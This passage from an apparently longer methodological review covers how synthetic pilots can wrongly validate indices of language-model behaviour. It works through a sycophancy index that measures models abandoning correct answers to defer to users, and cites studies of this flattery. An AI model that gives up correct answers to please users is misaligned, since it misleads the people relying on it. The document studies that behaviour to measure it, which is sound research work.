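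Cochinescu therefore added a check before the larger runs. The check set one part of the hidden state to an extreme, generated 24 replies per setting, and tested whether the text changed to match.

| Check | Pass mark | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words per sentence when the state calls for long sentences | At least 2, with an interval above zero | 3.33 (−0.46 to 7.09) | 5.74 (3.35 to 8.13) |
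| Groups of small words that become more common on request | 2 of 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Replies on the topic the state favours | 80% | 90% | 88% |

The smaller model failed on style but passed on topic, probably because the program put the topic into the question. The 1.5B model was the smallest tested that passed everything, so Cochinescu used it for the larger runs.

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used a similar check for simulated societies whose members have different personalities. Each model answered a 120-item personality questionnaire in character. One model put nine personality settings in almost the right order for agreeableness, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But its most and least agreeable characters were only 0.71 points apart on a five-point scale, and changing the mix of personalities barely affected how its societies behaved.

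Bin Tareaf then required a gap of at least one point as well as a high correlation. Two of the six models, both with 3 billion parameters, failed the check. Adding a rule after seeing a bad case is risky, but this one uses only the questionnaire answers, not the outcome of the experiment, and Bin Tareaf applied it to every model. The equivalent for F would be to check that a model told to defer "slightly" and one told to defer "strongly" give way at clearly different rates.

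### Results on the model that passed the check

The system still didn't meet the joint criterion after the check was passed. In the final run, with 56 scripted sequences per condition, it beat its rivals on novelty but not on consistency. The difference in consistency between the system and the random model of equal novelty was −0.006, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.008. Cochinescu could therefore rule out a gain of 0.02, the smallest considered meaningful under the plan.

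The check used extreme settings, one at a time, while the states that build up during a conversation are milder mixtures. A model can therefore respond to the hidden state in the check but show no effect in the experiment. Cochinescu suggests the model's default style dominated, but also accepts that the measure may have been too insensitive. The real run can't settle this, because nobody knows how consistent the replies truly were. The failure is evidence against the system as built, but it doesn't prove the consistency measure is invalid.

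The twins gave no better result. Different histories added only 0.003 to the divergence, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.019. The run had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of 0.039, the size the previous run suggested, so an effect that large is unlikely. The measure cannot resolve a much smaller one.

The final curve leveled off as predicted in 99.9% of the resampled data sets. But its halfway figure of 1.33 means the twins were further apart in the middle than at the end. Without a reliable difference between the two kinds of pair, we can't infer anything about the effect of history from the curve's shape. Evidently, a curve can meet a pass rule based on shape even when there is almost nothing to measure.

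Only the novelty effect appeared in the predicted direction in real models, and it was a fraction of its size in the synthetic data. Even this is weak evidence, because the program chooses replies for being new and the index then scores them for being new. Cochinescu acknowledges that the selection rule and the index match by construction.

Keeping the hidden state instead of resetting it raised consistency by 0.028 on the real model, but lowered it on the synthetic data. Cochinescu added this comparison after an earlier real run failed the original test of whether consistency builds up over time. The increase doesn't show that history matters, since a state that never changed could have the same effect.

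The paper lists ten changes to the protocol between the stages, including new questions for the twins, a switch from medians to means, and a looser rule for matching topic words. Cochinescu says most of them made it easier to pass. The main criteria failed anyway, which makes those failures more convincing.

### A preference for people it knows

In *Love for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a system that treats familiar users differently from strangers. It stores what each user has said, estimates their interests and current needs, and keeps a trust score that rises with each turn. Everyone gets a basic level of service, and users compete for a fixed surplus of attention based on trust and how long the relationship has lasted.

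The main measure compares the system's behaviour towards a known user and a stranger who ask the same questions:

D = (I + R + L + P) / 4.

The formula combines differences in unprompted contacts per session (I), references to shared history (R), reply length (L), and how well replies match the user's interests (P), scaled so that all four count equally. On synthetic data, D rose from 0.150 after 8 turns to 0.449 after 48. On the 0.5B model, it rose from 0.146 to 0.326, increasing at every measurement. Judged by the curve alone, the pilot had predicted the real result well.

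A more demanding test is to give the program another user's history. If D measures a preference for a particular person, it should fall sharply. The table shows how much D fell in each run and how answer quality changed relative to the unmodified model.

| Run | Simulated relationships | Final D | Lost with another user's history | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6 | 0.449 | 0.157 | Not given |
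| First real run | 4 | 0.326 | 0.070 | −0.084 |
| Revised system | 4 | 0.248 | 0.027 | +0.009 |
| Revised, new users | 6 | 0.301 | 0.095 | +0.022 |
| Revised, largest run | 16 | 0.230 | 0.023 | +0.004 |

About a third of D depended on the right history in the synthetic run, but only a tenth did in the largest real run. Most of D therefore reflects having some history, no matter whose. The drop of 0.023 barely exceeded the required 0.02, with a 90% interval from 0.005 to 0.037.

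### Why some of the agreement was mechanical

The system never sends unprompted messages. I is the number of contacts the program allocates to a user divided by the number of turns, so it involves no language model in either stage. In the largest run, D was 0.230, but without I it was 0.140, below the pass mark of 0.15. The four parts of D add up to about 4 × 0.230 = 0.92, and the three other than I add up to about 3 × 0.140 = 0.42, which leaves 0.50 for I. Divided by four, I contributed roughly 0.125 to D, more than half of its value.

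The program also partly determined the length of replies. It set a word count for each reply and told the model to match it exactly, using words copied from a list that the program supplied. The list was already weighted towards the known user's interests. The "real" stage therefore tested whether a small model could follow copying instructions well enough to preserve a pattern that the program had produced. Cochinescu similarly describes the comparison as a test of whether noise from the model disrupts the expected order.

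The stranger condition also had to score exactly zero, because it used the same prompts and random seeds as its comparison, which made the outputs identical.

### The cost to answer quality

Quality fell in the first real run, a loss the synthetic results had not indicated. Cochinescu scores quality as the average of relevance to the question and adequate length. This score fell by 0.084 (90% interval 0.060 to 0.109), more than the allowed margin of 0.05. The prompt contained so much about the user that replies drifted away from the question.

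The revised system gave the relationship less weight, cut the excerpt from the user's history from 60 words or word pieces to 12, and allowed one shared reference per reply. Quality recovered, but D fell. Cochinescu also recalculated the predicted curve from the new settings, which lowered its final value from 0.508 to 0.405. The amended protocol and the results entered the project's records together, so an outsider can't confirm which came first.

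The largest run added a second set of questions that were not used to tune the revision. Quality on these questions was 0.083 higher than the unmodified model's, again outside the margin. The quality formula gives longer replies higher scores, and the system wrote longer replies to users whose history it had. A gain is as much of a problem as a loss because the aim was to keep quality equal for a later study with human participants. The drop in D when the system used another user's history was also just short of its threshold on these questions, at 0.0198 instead of the required 0.02.

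Like the first paper, this one presents its synthetic results only as a check of the pipeline and of whether the criteria can distinguish the conditions, not as evidence about a language model.

### Expressed doubt, and a measure that reversed

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) contains the clearest failure of a measure itself. The paper describes a system that states an answer outright, hedges it strongly or mildly, or declines to answer, depending on its confidence and the information's source. All five checks passed on the synthetic data.

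One check asked whether the wording matched the system's accuracy. Each kind of wording has a nominal confidence: 0.9 for a plain statement, 0.6 for a mild hedge and 0.3 for a strong one. The error is

E = Σ (share of answers with that wording) × |accuracy − nominal confidence|,

so lower is better. On synthetic data, the full system scored 0.161 and a version that always sounded certain scored 0.237. On the 0.5B model, the full system scored between 0.25 and 0.27, while the version that always sounded certain scored between 0.0025 and 0.035. By this measure, the system with no expression of doubt was nearly perfect.

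The formula explains the reversal. A system that always sounds certain uses only one kind of wording, so its error is the distance between its accuracy and 0.9. The synthetic score of 0.237 implies an accuracy of about 66%, which followed from the number of false facts Cochinescu had planted. With the real model, the same version was right 90.6% of the time, almost exactly 0.9. The full system's mildly hedged answers were right 96.8% of the time, so their wording was too cautious and each one added a large error.

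The measure's pass on synthetic data therefore depended on the planted error rate. A stand-in that was right 90% of the time would have exposed the fault before any real model ran. Cochinescu had noted beforehand that the system's caution about some sources would conflict with this measure, but kept the check as written.

Other results changed less dramatically:

| Measure | Synthetic | Real model | Verdict on the real model |
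|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction in a version without memory | 6.5% | 2.9% | Just missed the required 3-point gap |
| Fall in confident false claims from tracking sources | 4.7 points | 1.2 points | Missed the required 2 points |
| True and false corrections accepted | 77% and 54% | 87.5% and 42.0% | Passed |
| Admissions of error that match a logged change | 73 of 73 | 42 of 42 | Passed |

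The last row was certain to pass because the program admits an error only when the log contains a change. The result for corrections is also weaker than it looks because the program accepts any correction about a fact it hasn't stored. For facts it had stored, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. The difference is clear, but its size depends on how many correct facts Cochinescu put in the reference documents.

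After the failure, Cochinescu introduced a different measure, the chance that a correct answer gets more confident wording than an incorrect one. A system that always uses the same wording scores exactly 0.5, however accurate it is. The full system scored 0.653. It scored 0.410 when its confidence came only from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and 0.661 when its confidence came from how often repeated answers agreed.

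A later run using only repeated answers met the new criterion, but all its conversations drew on the same 60 facts. When Cochinescu allowed for this, the interval for the score of 0.661 widened to 0.452–0.885, which includes the score expected from guessing.

### Other papers that report both stages

These three papers show particular ways that a measure can succeed in a synthetic pilot and then fail on real models, and some of these occur elsewhere. The papers can't establish a success rate for synthetic pilots, because they come from one author, share much of their design, and use models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. Their pass marks also differ so much in difficulty that counting passes and failures would mean little.

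*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested a score meant to detect answers that source documents don't support. The score combines three comparisons of the answer with the documents, mostly based on similarity of meaning. Sinha set a separate threshold for each dataset so that the score would catch about 95% of the false answers, then counted how many correct answers it wrongly flagged.

| Source of the false answers | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
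|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 100% |
| Several models, with errors marked by people (RAGTruth) | 88% |
| GPT-3 biographies, with errors marked by people (WikiBio) | 50% |

A swapped answer is usually about a different subject, so a score based on similarity can easily detect it. Language models' errors tend to stay on the subject. In HaluEval, false answers scored 0.332 on average and correct ones 0.302, whereas in the synthetic test swapped answers scored 0.493 and correct ones 0.110. The score had passed the synthetic test by detecting a change of subject, a rival cause in the sense used for F.

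The WikiBio figure is uncertain because only about 19 of the 238 texts were correct, while the other 92% contained errors. The HaluEval task itself was possible, though, since GPT-4o-mini caught 67% of the false answers when asked to judge them and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones. Sinha estimates that the similarity score would wrongly flag about 78% of the correct answers at a similar catch rate.

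The image-caption study by Wang and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it reports results by type of error. Gemini 3 Pro marked 72% of the wrong words in planted errors about colour but only 10% in real ones. For errors about numbers, the figures were 55% and 12%. Real errors were therefore harder to detect even within the same category, so a designer couldn't close the gap just by planting each type as often as it occurs naturally. Gemini had written the captions and may have been worse at detecting its own mistakes, but GPT-5.4 showed a similar drop on colour, from 70% to 7%.

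*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) has a related problem because it designed its synthetic tasks around the same behaviour that its metrics measure. It acknowledges that agreement between the two "could be self-fulfilling", so it also compares the metrics with results on two established tests, one of truthful answers and one of completing sequences of brackets.

Transfer can also work, as it did for *HalluPeer*'s detectors of false claims in peer reviews. Qwen3-32B planted the errors in the training data, so *HalluPeer* also tested the detectors on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models. The detectors' F1 on the first of three tasks changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, which makes it less likely that they relied on patterns specific to Qwen3-32B.

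## How can a pilot be designed so that a bad index fails?

Sinha's similarity score passed its synthetic test because the false answers were also off topic. Adding false answers that were on topic would have exposed the fault before any real data came in. Designers can plant such cases, and epidemiologists have worked out much of the method for doing so.

If people who take a drug fall ill more often, the drug may be harmful, or they may have been less healthy to begin with. A negative control is a second comparison that their earlier poor health would affect but the drug could not. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularised the idea in epidemiology with *Negative Controls*. They took it from laboratory scientists, who often leave out the active ingredient and check that the effect disappears.

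*Method Validity*, Schuemie's handbook chapter on analysing medical records, describes a study of childhood diseases and later multiple sclerosis. The researchers also included a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, which they did not believe cause multiple sclerosis. Two of the three were still significantly associated with it, so the study's other associations may be biased too.

A synthetic pilot can use the same logic, along with some safeguards from simulation research that each make an invalid index less likely to pass.

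| Safeguard | Fault it can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A generator by someone who doesn't know the index formula | Index and generator share an assumption | Another person's time |
| A second generator with different assumptions | The pass depends on one theory of the trait | More programming; results may conflict |
| Placebo changes to length, tone or topic | The index responds to surface features | More data and more false alarms |
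| Decoy indices, such as word count | The pilot is too easy | Almost nothing |
| Rival causes varied independently | The index confuses the trait with something else | Many more combinations to run |
| Noise and model error raised until the index breaks | The index works only on clean data | Extra runs |
| Predictions and pass rules frozen beforehand | The designer adjusts the test to get a pass | Honest mistakes become harder to correct |

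### Placebo changes and decoy indices

A placebo change alters the data in a way that should not change the index. For a flattery index computed from text, the designer could add a harmless sentence to every reply, switch the questions from geography to chemistry, or make the tone warmer, without changing how often the simulated model yields.

The placebo needs some chance of misleading the index. Schuemie gives the last digit of a social security number as an example of a useless negative control, because it is practically random and nothing is likely to bias it. Changing the file names of the conversations would be an equally useless placebo here.

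The placebo must also leave the trait unchanged, which is harder to guarantee. *SWAY* (2026) cites earlier findings that phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can significantly alter a model's output. A confident objection is slightly better evidence than a hesitant one, so a model could reasonably respond differently when one phrase replaces the other in the user's objection. A designer who uses warmth as a placebo has also decided to define flattery as giving way to the user rather than being pleasant.

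The designer can test the pilot by running a decoy through it, an index that nobody would accept as a measure of the trait and that should therefore fail. Suppose that simulated replies average 60 words when the model yields, because it apologises and gives a new answer, and 40 words when it doesn't. In the original pilot, the average length would then rise with every increase in s, from 41 words at s = 0 to 48.6 at s = 0.4, so word count would pass as a flattery index. The designer would have to match the lengths of the two kinds of reply before a pass could give much evidence that an index measures flattery.

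Published synthetic data can favor a bad index over a good one. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used replies at seven levels of sycophancy and had a language model rate them from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. Overt flattery averaged 0 at the two lowest levels and 4 at the three highest, rising by about 0.85 points per level overall. Conformity to the user's beliefs rose by only 0.15 points per level. A deliberately bad index that counted compliments would probably do well on these replies, while an index of giving way to the user would have little to detect.

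### Varying the rival cause, and a revised index

F fails when u, the probability that the model reconsiders in good faith, varies while s stays at zero, because the neutral request doesn't prompt the model to reconsider. The control condition also needs an objection, from a source other than the user.

The revised index, F′, uses the same objection attributed to a third party, such as "Someone else who read this answer thinks it is wrong." F′ is the share of correct answers abandoned after the user's objection minus the share abandoned after the third party's. If both objections prompt equal reconsidering and only the user's prompts flattery,

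P(survive third party's objection) = 0.95(1 − u)

P(survive user's objection) = 0.95(1 − u)(1 − s).

The difference is

F′ = 0.95(1 − u) − 0.95(1 − u)(1 − s) = 0.95(1 − u)s.

| s | u | Expected F | Expected F′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.190 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.380 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.152 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.608 | 0.228 |

Keeping the neutral request as a third condition is useful because it separates the two causes of F, reconsidering and deference. The third party's abandonment rate minus the neutral rate is 0.95u, which is the part due to reconsidering. F′ is the part due to deference, and the two add up to F. When s and u are both 0.2, reconsidering contributes 0.190 and deference contributes 0.152.

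F′ still isn't perfect. It falls from 0.190 to 0.152 as u rises from 0 to 0.2, because a model can't defer on an answer it has already changed in good faith. A model with s = 0.3 and u = 0.4 therefore scores 0.171, below the 0.190 of a less deferential model that never reconsiders.

A designer who varied one factor at a time would miss this interaction between s and u. With u at 0, F′ rises with s as it should, and with s at 0, F′ stays at 0 whatever u is. When running every combination is impractical, Morris and colleagues suggest using the results so far to predict an untried combination, then running it to check the prediction. Here, adding the separate effects of s and u predicts an F′ of 0.38 when both are 0.4, but the actual value is 0.228. Dividing F′ by the share of answers that survive the third party's objection would give exactly s, at least in this generator.

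### A second generator can change the verdict

Someone who knows the definition of flattery but not the formula for F might have included reconsidering from the start, but they might also have left it out, especially if they had read the same papers as the designer. An independent second generator is more useful when it uses a different theory of how the trait works.

Suppose that each answer has a confidence between 0 and 1, with the values spread evenly, and that the model abandons an answer when the objection outweighs its confidence. Anyone's objection has weight a, and the user's has an extra weight d, which represents deference. Ignoring chance, the third party's objection overturns a share a of the answers and the user's overturns a + d, provided the total is no more than 1. So

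F′ = (a + d) − a = d.

In this generator, F′ needs no correction, and the division that worked in the first generator can rank models wrongly. It gives d/(1 − a), so a model with d = 0.2 and a = 0.4 scores 0.33, while a model with d = 0.3 and a = 0 scores 0.30. A designer with only the first generator would probably have adopted the division as an improvement. In both generators, F′ is zero without deference and F isn't, so that result deserves more confidence than either version of the scale.

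*Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta‐analytic estimators* applied this approach to methods for combining the results of many studies. It tested 11 of them in simulations reproduced from four published papers to see how much the results depended on simulation design.

Where the designer plants the trait also matters. Schuemie describes how researchers make positive controls by adding simulated cases of illness to real records. Cases added at random lack the confounding present in the real ones, which makes the method under test look better than it is. The researchers therefore base each patient's chance of getting a simulated case on that patient's characteristics.

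The equivalent pilot for F′ concentrates yielding and reconsidering on the same uncertain questions. If s and u are both 0.4 on half of the questions and 0 on the rest, they still average 0.2, but F′ is 0.114 instead of 0.152. Even the divided version is too low, at 0.15 instead of 0.2.

### How close to zero is close enough?

Placebos and rival-cause tests both need a rule for deciding that nothing happened. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) advises setting this rule in advance. "No statistically significant change" is a poor choice because a small sample makes it easy to meet. For example, when s = 0 and u = 0.2, F should fail because its expected value is 0.19, but with 20 answers per condition, its difference from zero would be non-significant in more than half of the runs.

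Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that no finite sample can prove an association is exactly zero. They add that opposing biases can cancel out, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the comparison that matters.

A better rule sets a margin and requires the whole confidence interval to fall inside it, but this takes a lot of data. With a margin of ±0.05 and u = 0.4, F′ needs about 2,100 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of passing when s = 0. Generating that many is easy in a numerical simulation but could be expensive if a language model writes the replies. Using several placebos also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of six independent placebos has a 5% chance of failing a sound index, at least one will do so 26% of the time.

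The margin for counting a placebo as inert should be smaller than any effect the designer cares about. In the experiment with the invented Italian town, Degli Esposti allowed the festival placebo to differ from no message by up to 0.5 points on the ten-point trust scale, and the actual differences were at most 0.06. But the most positive message raised trust by only 0.20 to 0.35 points compared with no message, so it would also have counted as inert under that rule.

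### Raising the noise until the index breaks

Morris and colleagues distinguish simulations that show a method can work from those meant to "stretch or break" it. They think unrealistically extreme data can be useful in the second kind, because it shows when and how a method fails.

A pilot can lower the accuracy of the program that decides whether a reply kept or abandoned the answer. If the program misclassifies a share e of replies, equally often in both directions, every expected difference is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 200 answers per condition and u = 0, the chance of ordering s = 0.1 and s = 0.2 correctly falls from 98% with no errors to 91% at e = 0.1, 82% at e = 0.2 and 71% at e = 0.3.

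Errors that occur in only one condition are worse. If, after the user's objection, the program misclassified a tenth of the kept answers as abandoned, perhaps because those replies contain apologies, a model with no deference would score 0.095, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

A pilot can test the assumption behind F′ in the same way, by simulating models that reconsider more often when the user objects than when the third party does. F′ is then above zero even for a model that never defers. If the gap is 10 percentage points, that model scores as high as one that defers a tenth of the time and never reconsiders. The simulation can't show whether the gap in real models is that large, but it shows the designer how large a gap to look for.

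The designer should describe the added noise exactly. Lionheart complains that "5% random noise was added" often leaves readers unsure whether it means 5% of the largest measurement, which could exceed the small ones, or 5% of each. He also recommends repeating a test with many sets of random errors, since one set may be unusual.

### Freezing the rules without hiding the revisions

Fixing the rules before the pilot runs stops a designer from loosening a margin after seeing the result. The rules should cover the planted levels, placebos, decoys, expected order and pass mark. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a preregistration template based on the ADEMP checklist. Writing the plan first adds little work because, as Morris and colleagues point out, it can later serve as most of the methods section.

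Lionheart recommends going further with blind trials. For F′, a colleague could choose s and u for ten simulated models and hand over only the outcomes. The designer would rank the models before seeing those values. This prevents the designer from adjusting the index to fit known answers, but it doesn't help if the colleague's generator omits something the designer also overlooked.

A frozen plan can contain mistakes, and the designer should be free to fix them, but the revised version then needs fresh data and a clear label. Degli Esposti discloses in the abstract that one message had to be redesigned to restore the expected order. But the abstract also reports that all seven "pre-registered criteria" passed at every randomness setting, without mentioning that the criterion on message order had failed in its original form.

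### Moving to real models

F′ now depends on the assumption that a third party's objection prompts the model to reconsider as much as the user's objection does, but doesn't prompt flattery. No simulation can test this assumption, because the designer writes it into the generator.

Experiments by Shapira and colleagues offer some support. They attributed the same unsupported false claim to the user and to a neutral third party, and models followed the user more often, so a measure like F′ would probably be positive for such models. But the models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than the user. F′ could therefore be negative for a model that flatters if the third party were a professor. The claims in these experiments also named a specific wrong answer, whereas F′ uses a bare objection.

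Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, also use a third party's opinion as a control for flattery. They expect the control to cause some flattery itself, because mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user agrees with it. If the third party's objection made a model defer 10% of the time and the user's 20% of the time, with u at 0.2, F′ would be 0.076 instead of 0.152.

Tests at s = 0 wouldn't reveal this problem, because there is nothing to underestimate. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases towards zero, and that positive controls may work better. The real test should therefore include a model organism told to defer to the user, alongside the unaltered model.

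A first real test can be small. Five models with 200 correct answers in each of three conditions would take 3,000 conversations. The test could use the question filter from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the answer options swapped places. This removes some lucky guesses.

People should then label a sample of the replies as kept or abandoned without knowing who made the objection. If the scoring program gets 5 of 100 replies wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate is about 2% to 11%. A hundred labels per condition would therefore be enough to detect a large difference in error rate between conditions, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

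The pilot also needs models with outside evidence of how much they flatter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that pushback with no content overturned 38.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral-7B's and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. These models would test F′ across a wide range of flattery. However, the evidence is not fully independent, because plain flip rates mix deference with reconsidering, which is the fault F′ is meant to fix. Low rates are also hard to measure. If Gemma's true s were 0.008, F′ would need roughly 14,000 answers per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

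Human ratings would be better evidence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) develops a measure using psychologists' methods for questionnaires, with the first items drawn from research papers, blog posts and dictionary definitions. The scale covers more than giving way, so only moderate agreement with F′ would be unsurprising. With six models, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so a test this small can detect only strong agreement.

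An index's use determines what it has to get right. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compared simulated survey answers with real ones and found that the model with the smallest error for individual people didn't always best match the spread of answers. To rank chatbots, F′ has to put them in the right order, but to estimate how often a chatbot flatters, its values have to be right. F′ can't identify individual flattering replies, because it is a difference between two shares.

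The designer should decide in advance what each result would lead to. The margins below are only examples.

| Result on real models | What to do |
|---|---|
| The scorer's error rates differ between conditions by more than 5 points | Repair the scorer and repeat the synthetic pilot |
| F′ changes by more than 0.05 when another neutral third party makes the objection | Redesign the control |
| F′ doesn't separate the model told to defer from the unaltered one | Check that the instruction worked; if it did, stop |
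| Word count or the plain flip rate agrees with human ratings as well as F′ does | Use the simpler index or none |
| F′ passes all of these checks | Test more models and topics |

The fourth row is a reason to keep the decoys after the pilot. A new index may agree fairly well with human judgments and still add no information beyond a simple measure.

### What to report

Readers can judge a pilot only if they know how it could have failed. Reports in neighbouring fields often leave this out. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of these, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias with the main comparison. Morris and colleagues reviewed simulation studies and found that 69 of the 97 that used a parametric model took none of their parameter values from data.

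A report on a synthetic pilot should include at least the following:

- Who built the generator, and whether they knew the index formula. For F and F′, the same person designed both.
- What the index and generator share. Here, both assume that the two objections prompt equal reconsidering.
- The planted levels, where they came from, and the exact form of the noise.
- The frozen predictions and pass rules, with a date that outsiders can check.
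- Every revision, including whether it made passing easier.
- All failures, including placebos that moved the index and decoys that passed.
- The number of repetitions, the uncertainty in the results, and the code.
- A sentence that limits the claim.

That last sentence belongs in the abstract, where most readers will see it. An overstated summary of the flattery pilot might read:

> We validated F, a new index of flattery, on five models. It tracked true flattery perfectly.

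The models were simulated, "true flattery" was a probability that the designer chose, and the summary omits the test that F failed. An accurate version is longer:

In simulations written by the designer of the index, F rose with the planted rate of deference, but it also rose when models reconsidered their answers without deferring. We therefore replaced its control condition. The revised index, F′, stayed at zero without deference but was too low for models that often reconsidered. This result assumes that a third party's objection prompts as much reconsidering as the user's does, but no flattery. We have not tested that assumption on real language models, so these results do not show that F′ measures flattery in them.
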